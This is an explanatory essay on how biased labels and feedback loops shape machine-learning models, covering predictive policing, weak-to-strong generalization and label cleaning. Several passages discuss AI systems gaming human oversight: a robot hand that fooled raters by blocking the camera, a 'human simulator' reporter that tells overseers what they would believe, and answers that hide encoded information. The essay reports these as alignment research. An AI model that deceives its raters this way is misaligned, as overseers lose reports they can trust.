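Suppose the areas have equal crime and, for simplicity, the officer finds one crime on every visit. The urn starts with six red balls for A and four black ones for B, perhaps because of past over-policing, so the officer has a 60% chance of going to A. After a visit to A, 7 of the 11 balls are red, and the chance of going there next rises to 64%. Another visit to A makes it 8 of 12, or 67%. A visit to B then lowers it to 8 of 13, or 62%.

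A's share, averaged over all possible runs, stays at 60%, so feedback preserves the original bias on average. Any single run settles on a random share, often between 45% and 75%. If the urn starts with 600 red balls and 400 black ones, almost every run settles between 57% and 63%, because new records barely affect such a large stock. In both cases, nobody could learn from the records that the areas are equal.

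Small differences in crime are amplified. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B. The table uses a simplified version that divides 1,000 patrols each round according to the previous round's records.

| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
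| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
| 51 | 8 | 992 | 1 | 109 |

B has 52.4% of the crime, and the first round's records show this correctly. But the department then sends more patrols to B and counts what they find as new evidence about B, so each round multiplies the ratio of B's patrols to A's by another 1.1.

Ensign and colleagues prove that their urn model also ends with every patrol in B, but only in the very long run. The basic model never discards a record, and A's stock of records grows roughly as the 10/11 power of B's. If the two stocks start equal, B's must grow to about 31 billion times its initial size before B receives 90% of the patrols. Patrols concentrate much faster when old records are discarded. One simulation used Lum and Isaac's Oakland data and removed 1% of the records each day. Based on estimated drug use, two areas should have received 57% and 43% of the patrols, but within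 1,000 simulated days the first was receiving essentially all of them.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and both track true crime, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts B's long-run share at 53.6% in the 10% and 11% example, where the correct share is 52.4%. For the Oakland pair it gives 60% instead of 57%. On these assumptions, reports remove most of the error, though the paper is right that they can't remove all of it. But in simulations of PredPol's published algorithm, predictions seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports. The danger is greatest for crimes such as drug sales, which residents report far less often than burglaries and for which arrest data are already worst.

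Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how heavily police patrol the area. Suppose area A gets 900 patrols and area B gets 100, and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime. The records show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves nine in each, which matches the equal crime rates. Developers can do this to the input data without changing the prediction software, and in the simulations it brought patrols back to about the right shares.

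The correction works only if the department knows where its officers went and if an average patrol is equally likely to detect a given offence in either area. Suppose A and B have the same number of drug deals, but deals in A happen on the street, where officers notice 60% of them, while deals in B happen indoors, where officers notice 30%. The corrected records will still show twice as many deals in A. The correction removes the effect of sending more patrols to one area, but it leaves any label bias in what each patrol sees and records. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when crime data are skewed in this way.

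*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) classifies feedback loops by whether decisions change who enters the data, the individuals themselves, their recorded features, their outcomes or the model. Loops can also change the labellers. After their face experiment, Glickman and Sharot showed the biased classifier's answers to new participants, who had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time beforehand. While working with the classifier, they chose it 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the final block, even though they gave these answers before seeing its answer for the same array. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. If developers train the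 next model on those people's decisions, the labels will contain some of the first model's bias. Neither result shows how much bias would carry over through several generations of real products.

### Asking for facts or for a verdict

A model can also be harsher than people because its labellers were answering a different question. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four rules, covering dress, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule banned three things, such as large or aggressive dogs. For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments and had two sets of 20 online workers judge every item.

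One set of workers answered three factual questions about each item, such as whether the dog looked aggressive, without knowing about any rule. If a worker said yes to any of them, the researchers counted the item as a violation. The other set read the rule and decided whether the item broke it. Logically, the two methods should give the same result, but the factual questions produced more violations in all four datasets. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs.

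Some of this gap could arise because three questions give a worker three chances to say yes by mistake. A 5% error rate on each would produce false violations 14% of the time. But such errors cannot fully explain the gap, because workers who were judging the rule also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Telling the factual group about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not close the gap.

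Models trained on the factual labels learned the same severity. When Balagopalan and colleagues tested them against people's verdicts on new items, these models wrongly reported violations more often than models trained on verdicts. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy as much as randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels would.

The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone, whereas calling a dog aggressive seems to have no consequences. They did not test this explanation, and all their labellers were online workers, so trained moderators or judges might behave differently. Which answers are better is also debatable. Someone who thinks human enforcers are too lenient might prefer the factual labels, especially if that leniency favours some groups. But a company that wants to automate its moderators' decisions cannot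 assume that cheap, ready-made labels for "obscene language" will reproduce them, because a model trained on those labels may remove comments the moderators would have allowed.

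## Can a more capable model see past its labellers' mistakes?

Goldberg's formulas removed the psychologists' inconsistency but kept their consistent mistakes, because a formula whose only inputs are 11 test scores has no other knowledge with which to correct those mistakes. A large language model has already learned from textbooks, case reports and arguments among doctors before it is trained on labels, so it may contain the right answer to a question that its labellers get wrong. Researchers disagree about whether training on those labels would bring out the right answer or produce a better imitation of the labellers.

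### Random errors and regular ones

The hopeful view draws on experiments with random errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 random labels for every correct one to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network trained on the result still classified 91% of new images correctly.

The network can learn from these labels because the correct one is still the most common. Of every 101 labels given to images of sevens, one is a guaranteed "7", and about 10 of the 100 random ones also happen to be "7". That makes about 11, while each wrong digit gets about 10. With enough images, the network picks up the difference, but noisier labels require more data. With 10 random labels per correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels (22,000 in all) to reach 90% accuracy. With 50 per correct one, it needed 10,000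 (510,000 in all).

Larger networks were generally more robust to label errors, and errors that favoured particular wrong digits did little harm as long as the right digit remained slightly more common than any wrong one. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a general version of this result for errors spread evenly over K possible labels. With unlimited data, certain networks reach the best achievable accuracy as long as the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten digits.

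In these experiments, an error could depend on the true digit but not on the image itself, whereas human mistakes often depend on the image. Suppose 8% of a collection's images are plain sevens and 2% are sevens with a bar through the stem, which the labellers have never seen and always record as "4". Then 98% of the labels are correct, compared with 11% in the MNIST experiment. A simple network that can't distinguish the two kinds of seven will call them all "7", because that is their more common label. A more capable network will detect the bar and call every barred seven a "4".

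The clinic example, where clinicians recorded 60% of the ill people in group B, falls in between. If a model had test results good enough to identify every ill person, and the clinicians missed people at random within the group, "ill" would still be the more common label for ill people. A model that outputs the likelier label would therefore classify all of them correctly, but it would give each a 60% probability of being ill when the test results make the illness certain.

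Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, expects raters' mistakes to be regular and easy to describe, like the crossed sevens. He argues that the best predictor of human ratings therefore also predicts the mistakes, which means a more capable model would learn them better. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) reports that he seemed tentatively optimistic about handling this problem in the machine learning of the time, but expected trouble with sufficiently powerful systems.

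Optimists reply that real training never finds the best possible predictor. Chatbots get most of their ability from predicting text, and RLHF changes them only modestly because it penalizes moving too far from the starting model. GPT-4 could explain how to bribe or threaten a rater but did not try to during training. Pessimists answer that empty threats and promises seldom work on raters, so training would not have reinforced them, while subtler tricks do work. In 2017, researchers used human ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping.

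The robot hand was trained from scratch, so it is weak evidence about a model already trained on much of the internet. That earlier training could help a model see past its labellers' mistakes, but it could also help the model reproduce or exploit them, because the same text contains information about what is true, what people tend to believe and what fools them.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues, writing for the Alignment Research Center, illustrate the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery while the owner watches through a camera. Part of the system, called the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show for a possible sequence of actions. People judge which forecasts look good, and the system learns to choose actions whose forecasts they would approve.

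Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might end with a robber placing a screen that shows a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The forecast would look perfect, but the predictor could hardly have got it right without representing the screen somewhere in its calculations. Latent knowledge is information like this that a model uses but does not report.

To extract this information, developers could train a reporter, an additional component that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can check the answers only in situations simple enough for people to know what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in those situations. A *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor has calculated about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video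 and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Human label: still there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber gives up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robber takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| Robber leaves a clue that labellers always miss | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robber hides the theft with a method beyond human understanding | Not in the training data | No | Yes |

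If the training data contain only cases like the first two rows, both reporters get a perfect score. The translator is marked wrong on every case like the third row, so with 10 of them among 10,000 cases, it scores 99.9% and the simulator scores 100%. The same thing happened in the clinic example, where the model that copied the clinicians outscored the truthful one. Only predictable mistakes have this effect, because a simulator cannot anticipate accidental ones.

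Even with perfect labels, the simulator may be easier to learn than the translator. The simulator needs a model of how people reason about the vault, and the size of that model does not depend on how advanced the predictor is. The translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's. If the predictor represents the room as trillions of particles, "diamond" corresponds to a large, complicated pattern among them. So if training favours simpler solutions, it could produce the simulator once the predictor is complex enough. A predictor that forecasts human behaviour may also already contain a model of people, which the reporter could reuse.

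### Why the obvious fixes are not guaranteed to work

Christiano and colleagues tested each proposed fix by looking for a plausible case in which it would fail. Several of the fixes improve the labels. For example, suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could exploit. Someone plans a trick using one of them and labels the result, while an ordinary observer thinks of three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong, but one that imitates an extremely thorough person, who checks all 100 weaknesses, gets it right. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants might teach people the physics, but training could give a predictor such knowledge faster than any assistant can explain it.

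Other fixes leave the labels alone and try to penalise the simulator for some telltale property.

| Proposed fix | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Penalise complicated reporters | With a large predictor, the translator may be the more complicated one |
| Penalise reporters that wait for the final video forecast | What people will believe can be settled before the truth is, as when a robber disables the camera and only then decides whether to steal |
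| Penalise answers that don't fit together across cases | A reporter can imitate a person and also satisfy every check that people know how to apply |
| Penalise answers that change abruptly when the predictor's state barely changes | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change |
| Reward answers that another AI finds useful | The reporter can encode information in its phrasing, or in answers nobody can check |

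The last two rows come from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge"). The contest received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, though most proposals explored approaches the organisers had already considered.

A counterexample of this kind shows that a fix could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues are looking for a method that works in the worst case, and they do not claim to know which reporter ordinary training would find. They call their own objection to the consistency check "very far from watertight". Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

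Some experimental evidence suggests that a model can give a wrong answer while representing the right one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and only then. The researchers fitted probes, which are simple classifiers, to the models' internal activity. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit the probe.

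This is encouraging, but these models had to answer correctly whenever Bob was absent, so training encouraged them to keep the right answer available. Training only on the flawed labels doesn't encourage this. Methods that look for a model's knowledge without human labels, discussed later, also have difficulty distinguishing what is true from what people would say.

### Weak teachers and strong students

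In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) turned this question into an experiment researchers could already run. They used a small language model in place of the fallible human and a large one in place of the more capable AI. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new cases, and then trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers.

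The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that does no better than its supervisor has recovered none of the gap, and any recovery above zero counts as weak-to-strong generalization.

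Students almost always did, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the student was only a little larger |
| Predicting ChatGPT raters' preferences | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

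The last task is the closest to how companies train chatbots, and it had the worst results. Letting the student first read the conversations, without the ratings, raised its recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. But the "correct answers" here were the human raters' choices. A student that recovered the whole gap would have matched a large model trained directly on those choices, including any preference for confident mistakes it learned from them. The task therefore tests whether a model can see past a small model's errors, but not the raters' errors.

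Burns and colleagues also tried to make the student more confident in its own answers by replacing each label with a blend of the supervisor's label and the student's current answer. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, the student leans towards "true", and the student's answer has a weight of 0.75. The new target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the method raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

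The method requires an estimate of how common each answer is. The researchers had roughly balanced their datasets, so they chose a cut-off that made the student's own answer "true" for exactly half of each batch. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating each answer's share from the supervisor's predictions. In the clinic, that estimate would be 12% for group B, which is the number that needs correcting.

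The derivation for a perfect learner implies that, with unlimited data, a student that fits the labels should copy its supervisor exactly and recover none of the gap between them. The gains come from training that stops before the student fully copies its supervisor. When the gap between the models was large, students often improved and then got worse within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that point required correct answers.

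Contrary to Yudkowsky's expectation, larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of other, smaller models, at least with limited data.

### Which mistakes the student inherits

The structure of the mistakes in the labels mattered more than their number. In one test with science questions, Burns and colleagues built supervisors that used only some of the student model's own internal features, so the student could reproduce their mistakes exactly. The student hardly improved on these supervisors. When the researchers instead introduced the same number of label errors at random, the student did far better than its labels.

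Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a formula for this. They split a supervisor's error into a part that the student is able to represent and a part that it is not. In their simplest case, with error measured as an average square,

supervisor's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

student's error = representable part + A

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student inherits the representable part in full and filters out the rest, so it beats its supervisor when the unrepresentable part is larger than A.

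A less accurate supervisor can therefore produce a more accurate student. Suppose one supervisor has an error of 5, of which the student can represent only 1, and another has an error of 3, all of which the student can represent. If A is 0.5, the first supervisor's student has an error of 1.5 and the second's has an error of 3.5.

The formula partly supports both expectations. A more capable student can represent more patterns, which lowers A but also means it filters out less of the supervisor's error. The penalty for a non-European name at St George's was one of the simplest patterns a model could represent, so any student given the names would have learned it. A student would have filtered out most of the effect of an assessor's mood on a particular afternoon, because the application form doesn't record it.

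Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data is not enough to determine which supervisors to trust. They construct two situations with identical cases and supervisor labels but different correct answers, so that a supervisor who helps the student in one situation harms it in the other. This is an example of the identifiability problem discussed in the next section. A small number of correct labels can resolve it. The number needed depends mainly on the supervisors being compared, not on the size of the student. The results apply to students that learn in a linear way, such as a simple classifier on top of a frozen network, and do not extend to ordinary training of the whole network.

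*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), another theoretical paper, also concludes that a student can be trained too much on its teacher's labels. Its other conclusion is that the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated. The clinicians are not well calibrated, because they record too little illness in group B.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that a student need not be more capable than its teacher to outperform it. In their simplest model, the two have the same capacity and training rule, and the student does better only when the number of teacher-labelled examples falls within a certain range. It learns too little from too few examples and picks up the teacher's noise from too many. In a second model, where the student is larger, more labels can also help under some conditions,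 provided the student is large enough. They cite experiments on language models in which extra teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. A company that collects more labels from the same source may therefore be removing the limit that let its model outperform that source.

### Unfamiliar cases

In the original experiments, the supervisor learned from the same kind of data that it later labelled. Human labellers often don't have this advantage. A radiologist who trained on one hospital's scanner may misread images from another.

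In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the more capable student trained on those labels performed worse than its supervisor.

Their remedy uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one, starting from the cases where they all agree. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, without access to correct labels. This helps when supervisors fail in different ways, but the method would begin by training on any mistakes they all share.

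Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied misleading associations, such as telling cows from camels by whether the background is pasture or desert. Animals on the "wrong" background are a minority. They prove, for a simplified regression model, that a student with enough teacher-labelled examples always beats its teacher if this minority makes up the same share of the teacher's training data and of the examples it labels. If the two shares differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows, and it can disappear no matter how many examples there are.

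Suppose 5% of the teacher's training pictures belonged to the minority. If the teacher then labels a set that is 10% minority, the squared difference between the two shares is 0.0025. If it labels a set that is 50% minority, the squared difference is 0.2025, 81 times as large. Balancing the pictures after the teacher has been trained can therefore reduce how much the student improves on the teacher.

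Liu and colleagues improved results across ten pairs of models by retraining each student on the cases where it was most confident. This should help when bad labels leave the student uncertain. The labels for the crossed sevens all agree, so the student would be confidently wrong about them and the retraining would keep the mistake.

### Are small models' mistakes like people's?

The case for optimism depends on whether a small model is a fair stand-in for a person. Burns and colleagues give two reasons for doubt, one of which is that human labellers may be easier to imitate. Their large models had read enormous amounts of human writing, but pretraining had not specifically taught them to imitate small models. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may copy a human labeller much more easily than these models copied a small one.

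To test how much this matters, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to each prompt, so the student only had to repeat it. Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the method that encourages students to favour their own predictions, it fell from around 80% to about 5%. This is an extreme case, because no real dataset prints the labeller's answer in the question. But it shows that the students' success depended on their supervisors' mistakes being hard to predict, and Yudkowsky denies that people's mistakes are hard to predict.

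The other doubt is that many of the language tasks resembled material that was probably in the large models' pretraining data, so the weak labels may only have brought out what the models had already learned. Burns and colleagues checked this with image models pretrained without labels. Two students trained by a supervisor with 56.6% accuracy reached 60.7% and 64.2%, recovering 58% and 42% of the gap. Students can therefore improve on a weak supervisor even when the answers were not in their pretraining data, at least when classifying photographs.

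Small models also fail for different reasons than people do. A small model gets a science question wrong because it lacks capacity that a larger model can easily have. Some human mistakes are similar. The hurried raters in Wen and colleagues' reading task had no time to check the whole passage, so they missed information that a model able to read all of it would have. Weak-to-strong results are most relevant to errors like these.

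The results of Burns and colleagues are less relevant when labellers share a belief or a habit, because the other text the model was trained on may reflect it. If clinicians everywhere overlook the same illness in group B, then the textbooks and case reports in the training data will mostly have come from those clinicians. A more capable model would find that these texts consistently describe group B as healthy. Burns and colleagues propose checking their results with human supervisors, for example by having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest models. That would replace a small model's mistakes with human ones, but adults have already corrected those mistakes in the text the model learned from.

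## Can curating the data remove the bias?

A more capable model may copy its labellers' mistakes, so developers can try to fix the labels before training. Data curation includes selecting, cleaning, rebalancing and relabelling the training data. It removes many kinds of mistake, but it cannot remove label bias if the curator has only the records to work with.

### Two worlds with the same records

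The clinic's records list 18% of group A and 12% of group B as ill. In the example so far, 20% of each group is ill and clinicians miss more of the ill people in group B. The same records could also come from a second world, in which illness really is less common in group B and the clinicians miss nobody.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ill, group A | 20% | 18% |
| Truly ill, group B | 20% | 12% |
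| Ill people recorded, group A | 90% | 100% |
| Ill people recorded, group B | 60% | 100% |
| **Recorded as ill, group A** | 18% | 18% |
| **Recorded as ill, group B** | 12% | 12% |

Any spreadsheet the clinic could produce is equally likely in both worlds. A curator may delete duplicates, drop odd cases, balance the groups or request ten million more rows, but these steps have the same results in both worlds. If they produce equal rates of illness in World 1, they also do so in World 2, where equal rates are wrong. Someone who thought World 1 twice as likely as World 2 before seeing the records should still think so afterwards.

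The general form follows from the equation for what a perfect learner reproduces:

P(Y=1|X) = r · P(Y\*=1|X) + f · P(Y\*=0|X)

The records determine only the left-hand side. The right-hand side has three unknowns for every value of X: the true rate, the share r of true cases recorded, and the share f of other cases recorded by mistake. If clinicians never record a healthy person as ill, the true rate in group B could be anything from 12% to 100%. If they sometimes do, it could be anything from 0% to 100%, because r = f = 12% reproduces the records whatever the true rate is. The target is therefore not identifiable, meaning that more than one answer is consistent with the data and the stated assumptions.

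More detailed features can reveal a disparity in the labels, but the records alone can't show whether bias caused it. Suppose 200 people in each group have a raised blood marker, and clinicians record 180 of them as ill in group A but only 120 in group B. That gap would be a good reason to investigate. It could come from biased diagnosis, but it would also appear if the marker were a less reliable sign of illness in group B. Ruling out that second explanation requires knowledge about the marker that the records don't contain.

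According to *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, the presence of label bias "cannot be determined on the basis of data alone", partly because bias depends on what the developers want to predict.

### Inferring values from behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a parallel result about inferring what people want from what they do. It represents a person by a reward function R, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour π and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the behaviour perfectly looks for a planner and reward function that produce it, so that p(R) = π.

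Every reward function passes this test, because for any reward function R and any policy π, there is a planner that ignores R and always outputs π. The proof takes one line. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that preferring the simplest explanation, researchers' usual response to results like this, doesn't help here.

Take a rater who often picks confident answers over accurate ones. Most people would say that the rater values accuracy but sometimes mistakes confidence for it. Other explanations fit the same choices:

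- The rater wants exactly what they choose and never makes a mistake.
- The rater wants nothing and chooses out of habit.
- The rater wants inaccurate answers but pursues the opposite of what they want, with the usual mistakes on top.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The first two explanations are among the simplest because a short program can build them directly from the behaviour. The third is about as simple as the sensible explanation, since it adds only two minus signs. The sensible explanation probably needs a longer program than the first two, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies.

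That last step is the weakest, because the argument for it is qualitative and the paper states it as a conjecture. The lengths also depend on the programming language, although the result holds for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Even without the conjecture, the minus signs show that simplicity cannot distinguish a set of values from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake. People can judge one another's values, and often agree, because they share such assumptions. A developer makes one by assuming that somebody asking about two medicines wants the truth. That assumption is very safe, but it didn't come from the preference labels.

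### Finding label errors

Slips of the keyboard and one labeller's odd habits are easier to find, because most of the other records contradict them. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a widely used method of looking for such contradictions:

1. Train a model on part of the data and have it predict the labels of the rest. Rotate the parts until every case has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
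2. For each label, average the probability that the model gives it among the cases that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. If the model's probability for some other label reaches that label's threshold, count the case as a likely error.
4. Remove the likely errors, reweight the remaining cases and train again.

Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, carried the broader label "projectile". Their method also beat seven others at learning from a standard image collection with noisy labels.

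It assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, which is false in the clinic, where it also depends on the group. Suppose the raised marker is in fact a perfect sign of illness in both groups. A model that sees the marker and the group gives people with a raised marker a 90% chance of being recorded as ill in group A and a 60% chance in group B. The threshold for "ill" is the average over the 300 people whom the clinicians recorded as ill:

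(180 × 0.9 + 120 × 0.6) / 300 = 0.78

The 20 people whom clinicians missed in group A are above this threshold, and the 80 they missed in group B are below it. If the hospital corrects the labels that the method flags, group A's recorded rate rises to the true 20% while group B's stays at 12%, so cleaning widens the gap from six percentage points to eight.

A separate threshold for each group would correctly label all 80 as ill. But if the marker were a weaker sign of illness in group B, the same change would label 80 healthy people as ill.

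Flagged errors don't always match what people would call errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a mismatch between the two on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

### The 6.16% audit

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, looked for label errors in 11 datasets for training harmless language models. They flagged and changed 6.16% of the labels on average, with a range of 2.2% to 15.1%.

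They had no true labels to compare with, so they assumed that texts with similar meanings have the same true label. Their program turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, found the most similar texts, and flagged the text's label if it differed from their labels. The 6.16% is therefore an estimate of how often labels conflict with those of similar texts in the same dataset. People checked only some of the results.

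Part of the figure comes from how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. In Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, raters had chosen the less harmful of two conversations. Zhu and colleagues split up each pair and labelled one conversation harmless and the other harmful, even where both were harmful. They flagged 15.1% of those labels, but only 5.4% of the comparisons when they kept the pairs together. In a second dataset, where each exchange was given the label of the whole conversation, they flagged 12.4%. Without these two datasets, the average is about 4.5%.

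Many of the flagged labels seem to be wrong. The team sampled 2,000 online comments, half of which the program had flagged, and had in-house workers relabel the disputed ones. Training on the cleaned labels raised one model's score against the new labels from 47 to 54 out of 100, and another's from 41 to 55. But the method can fail when most raters share a prejudice. If they mark most tweets in African American English as offensive, the nearest neighbours of any such tweet will mostly carry that label too, and the program will flag the few that raters labelled correctly.

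Preference labels are often checked against other models. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared raters' choices in HH-RLHF, the dataset in which Sharma and colleagues found a preference for agreement, with the scores of eight leading reward models. For 26% of the comparisons, at most three of the eight models agreed with the rater. Three annotators then judged a small sample again. In some cases they sided with all eight models against the original rater, and Yeh and colleagues classified 64% of those cases as plain mistakes. In one, a user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the rater chose a reply that suggested board games.

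GPT-4 judged the chatbot trained on automatically cleaned labels at least as good as one trained on the original labels in 77% of comparisons. Cleaning probably removed many accidental labeling errors. But GPT-4 and the reward models used for cleaning all learned partly from preference data, so they may have the same biases as the raters. In the earlier example, raters picked a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one 61% of the time. A committee of reward models with the same bias would flag the 39% of labels that favored the correct answer as unreliable.

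### Asking several raters

Another way to clean labels is to collect several for each case and take the majority. Suppose three raters each get 30% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

If three raters are each wrong 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, taking the majority answer lowers the error to 21.6%. The majority is still wrong 30% of the time if all three make the same mistakes because they learned from the same textbook. Real raters are probably somewhere in between. In the last column below, a shared belief misleads all three on 20% of the questions, and each errs independently on an eighth of the rest, so each is still wrong 30% of the time.

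| Raters | Independent errors | Identical errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 30% | 23.4% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 30% | 20.1% |

Adding raters quickly removes independent mistakes but leaves the mistakes that raters share. It is also expensive; Zhu and colleagues put the cost of ten judgements per label for one collection of two million comments at roughly two million dollars.

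A majority vote gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the true answers. The method, developed for patient records, alternates between two steps. The first estimates the probability of each possible true answer, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable. The second compares each rater's answers with those estimates and updates the rater's error rates. The steps repeat until the estimates stabilize.

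It may seem surprising that this can work without any true answers. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and each rater is equally likely to err on either kind. If raters i and j have error rates eᵢ and eⱼ and err independently, they agree with probability aᵢⱼ, where

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ)

Three raters give three such equations, which is enough to find three error rates. If the first two raters agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, their error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. The opposite rates of 90%, 80% and 70% fit the data equally well, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's minus signs, so we also have to assume that raters are right more often than wrong.

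Independence matters even more. Suppose two clinicians overlook the same 30% of cases because they trained together, while a third errs on 10% of cases, independently of them. The first two always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third 66% of the time. The equations then give an error rate of 0% for the first two and 34% for the third, so the method treats the most accurate clinician as the least reliable.

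### Collecting more data

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* tested the effect of collecting more labels from a biased source. The experiments used active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which cases to send for labelling. Some of the algorithms chose cases partly to make the model fairer.

The first experiment used US census data, and the recorded label was whether a person earned more than $50,000. About a third of the men and a tenth of the women did. To create a target that differed from the recorded label, the researchers switched randomly chosen women from "no" to "yes" until women had the same rate of "yes" as men. They trained a model on 10 recorded labels and let a fairness-seeking algorithm request up to 200 more.

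The model was more accurate for women than for men when scored against the recorded labels, and the gap shrank as the data grew. But it was less accurate for women when scored against the target, and that gap widened. An algorithm that uses the recorded labels to find the worse-served group would have requested more data on men.

The researchers invented this target, and no model could have predicted which women they would switch at random. The second experiment used real labels for 1,471 tweets, each judged by about ten crowdworkers. For each tweet's recorded label, the researchers took the answer of the worker most biased against African American English, which they describe as a worst case. For the target, they used earlier majority votes by workers told to consider context and not just the presence of particular words. Again, the gap between dialects shrank when measured against the recorded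 labels but grew when measured against the target.

The target in the tweet experiment also came from people, so it may be biased too. The team's other algorithms, including random selection, gave similar results. A model trained on only ten labels has hardly learned anything, and it picks up the bias from further biased labels along with everything else.

### Detecting bias without correct labels

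Two studies from 2026 tested whether software can detect label bias, even if it can't correct the bias. In one, Parikh and colleagues adapted confident learning to outlines in images. Using 30,000 photographs of faces, they shrank the outlines for a known share of the women. The method estimated an error rate for women of 3.1% when no outlines were altered, 9.3% when a quarter of the women's outlines were too small, and 15.0% when half were. The estimate for men stayed near 3%. The method also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small.

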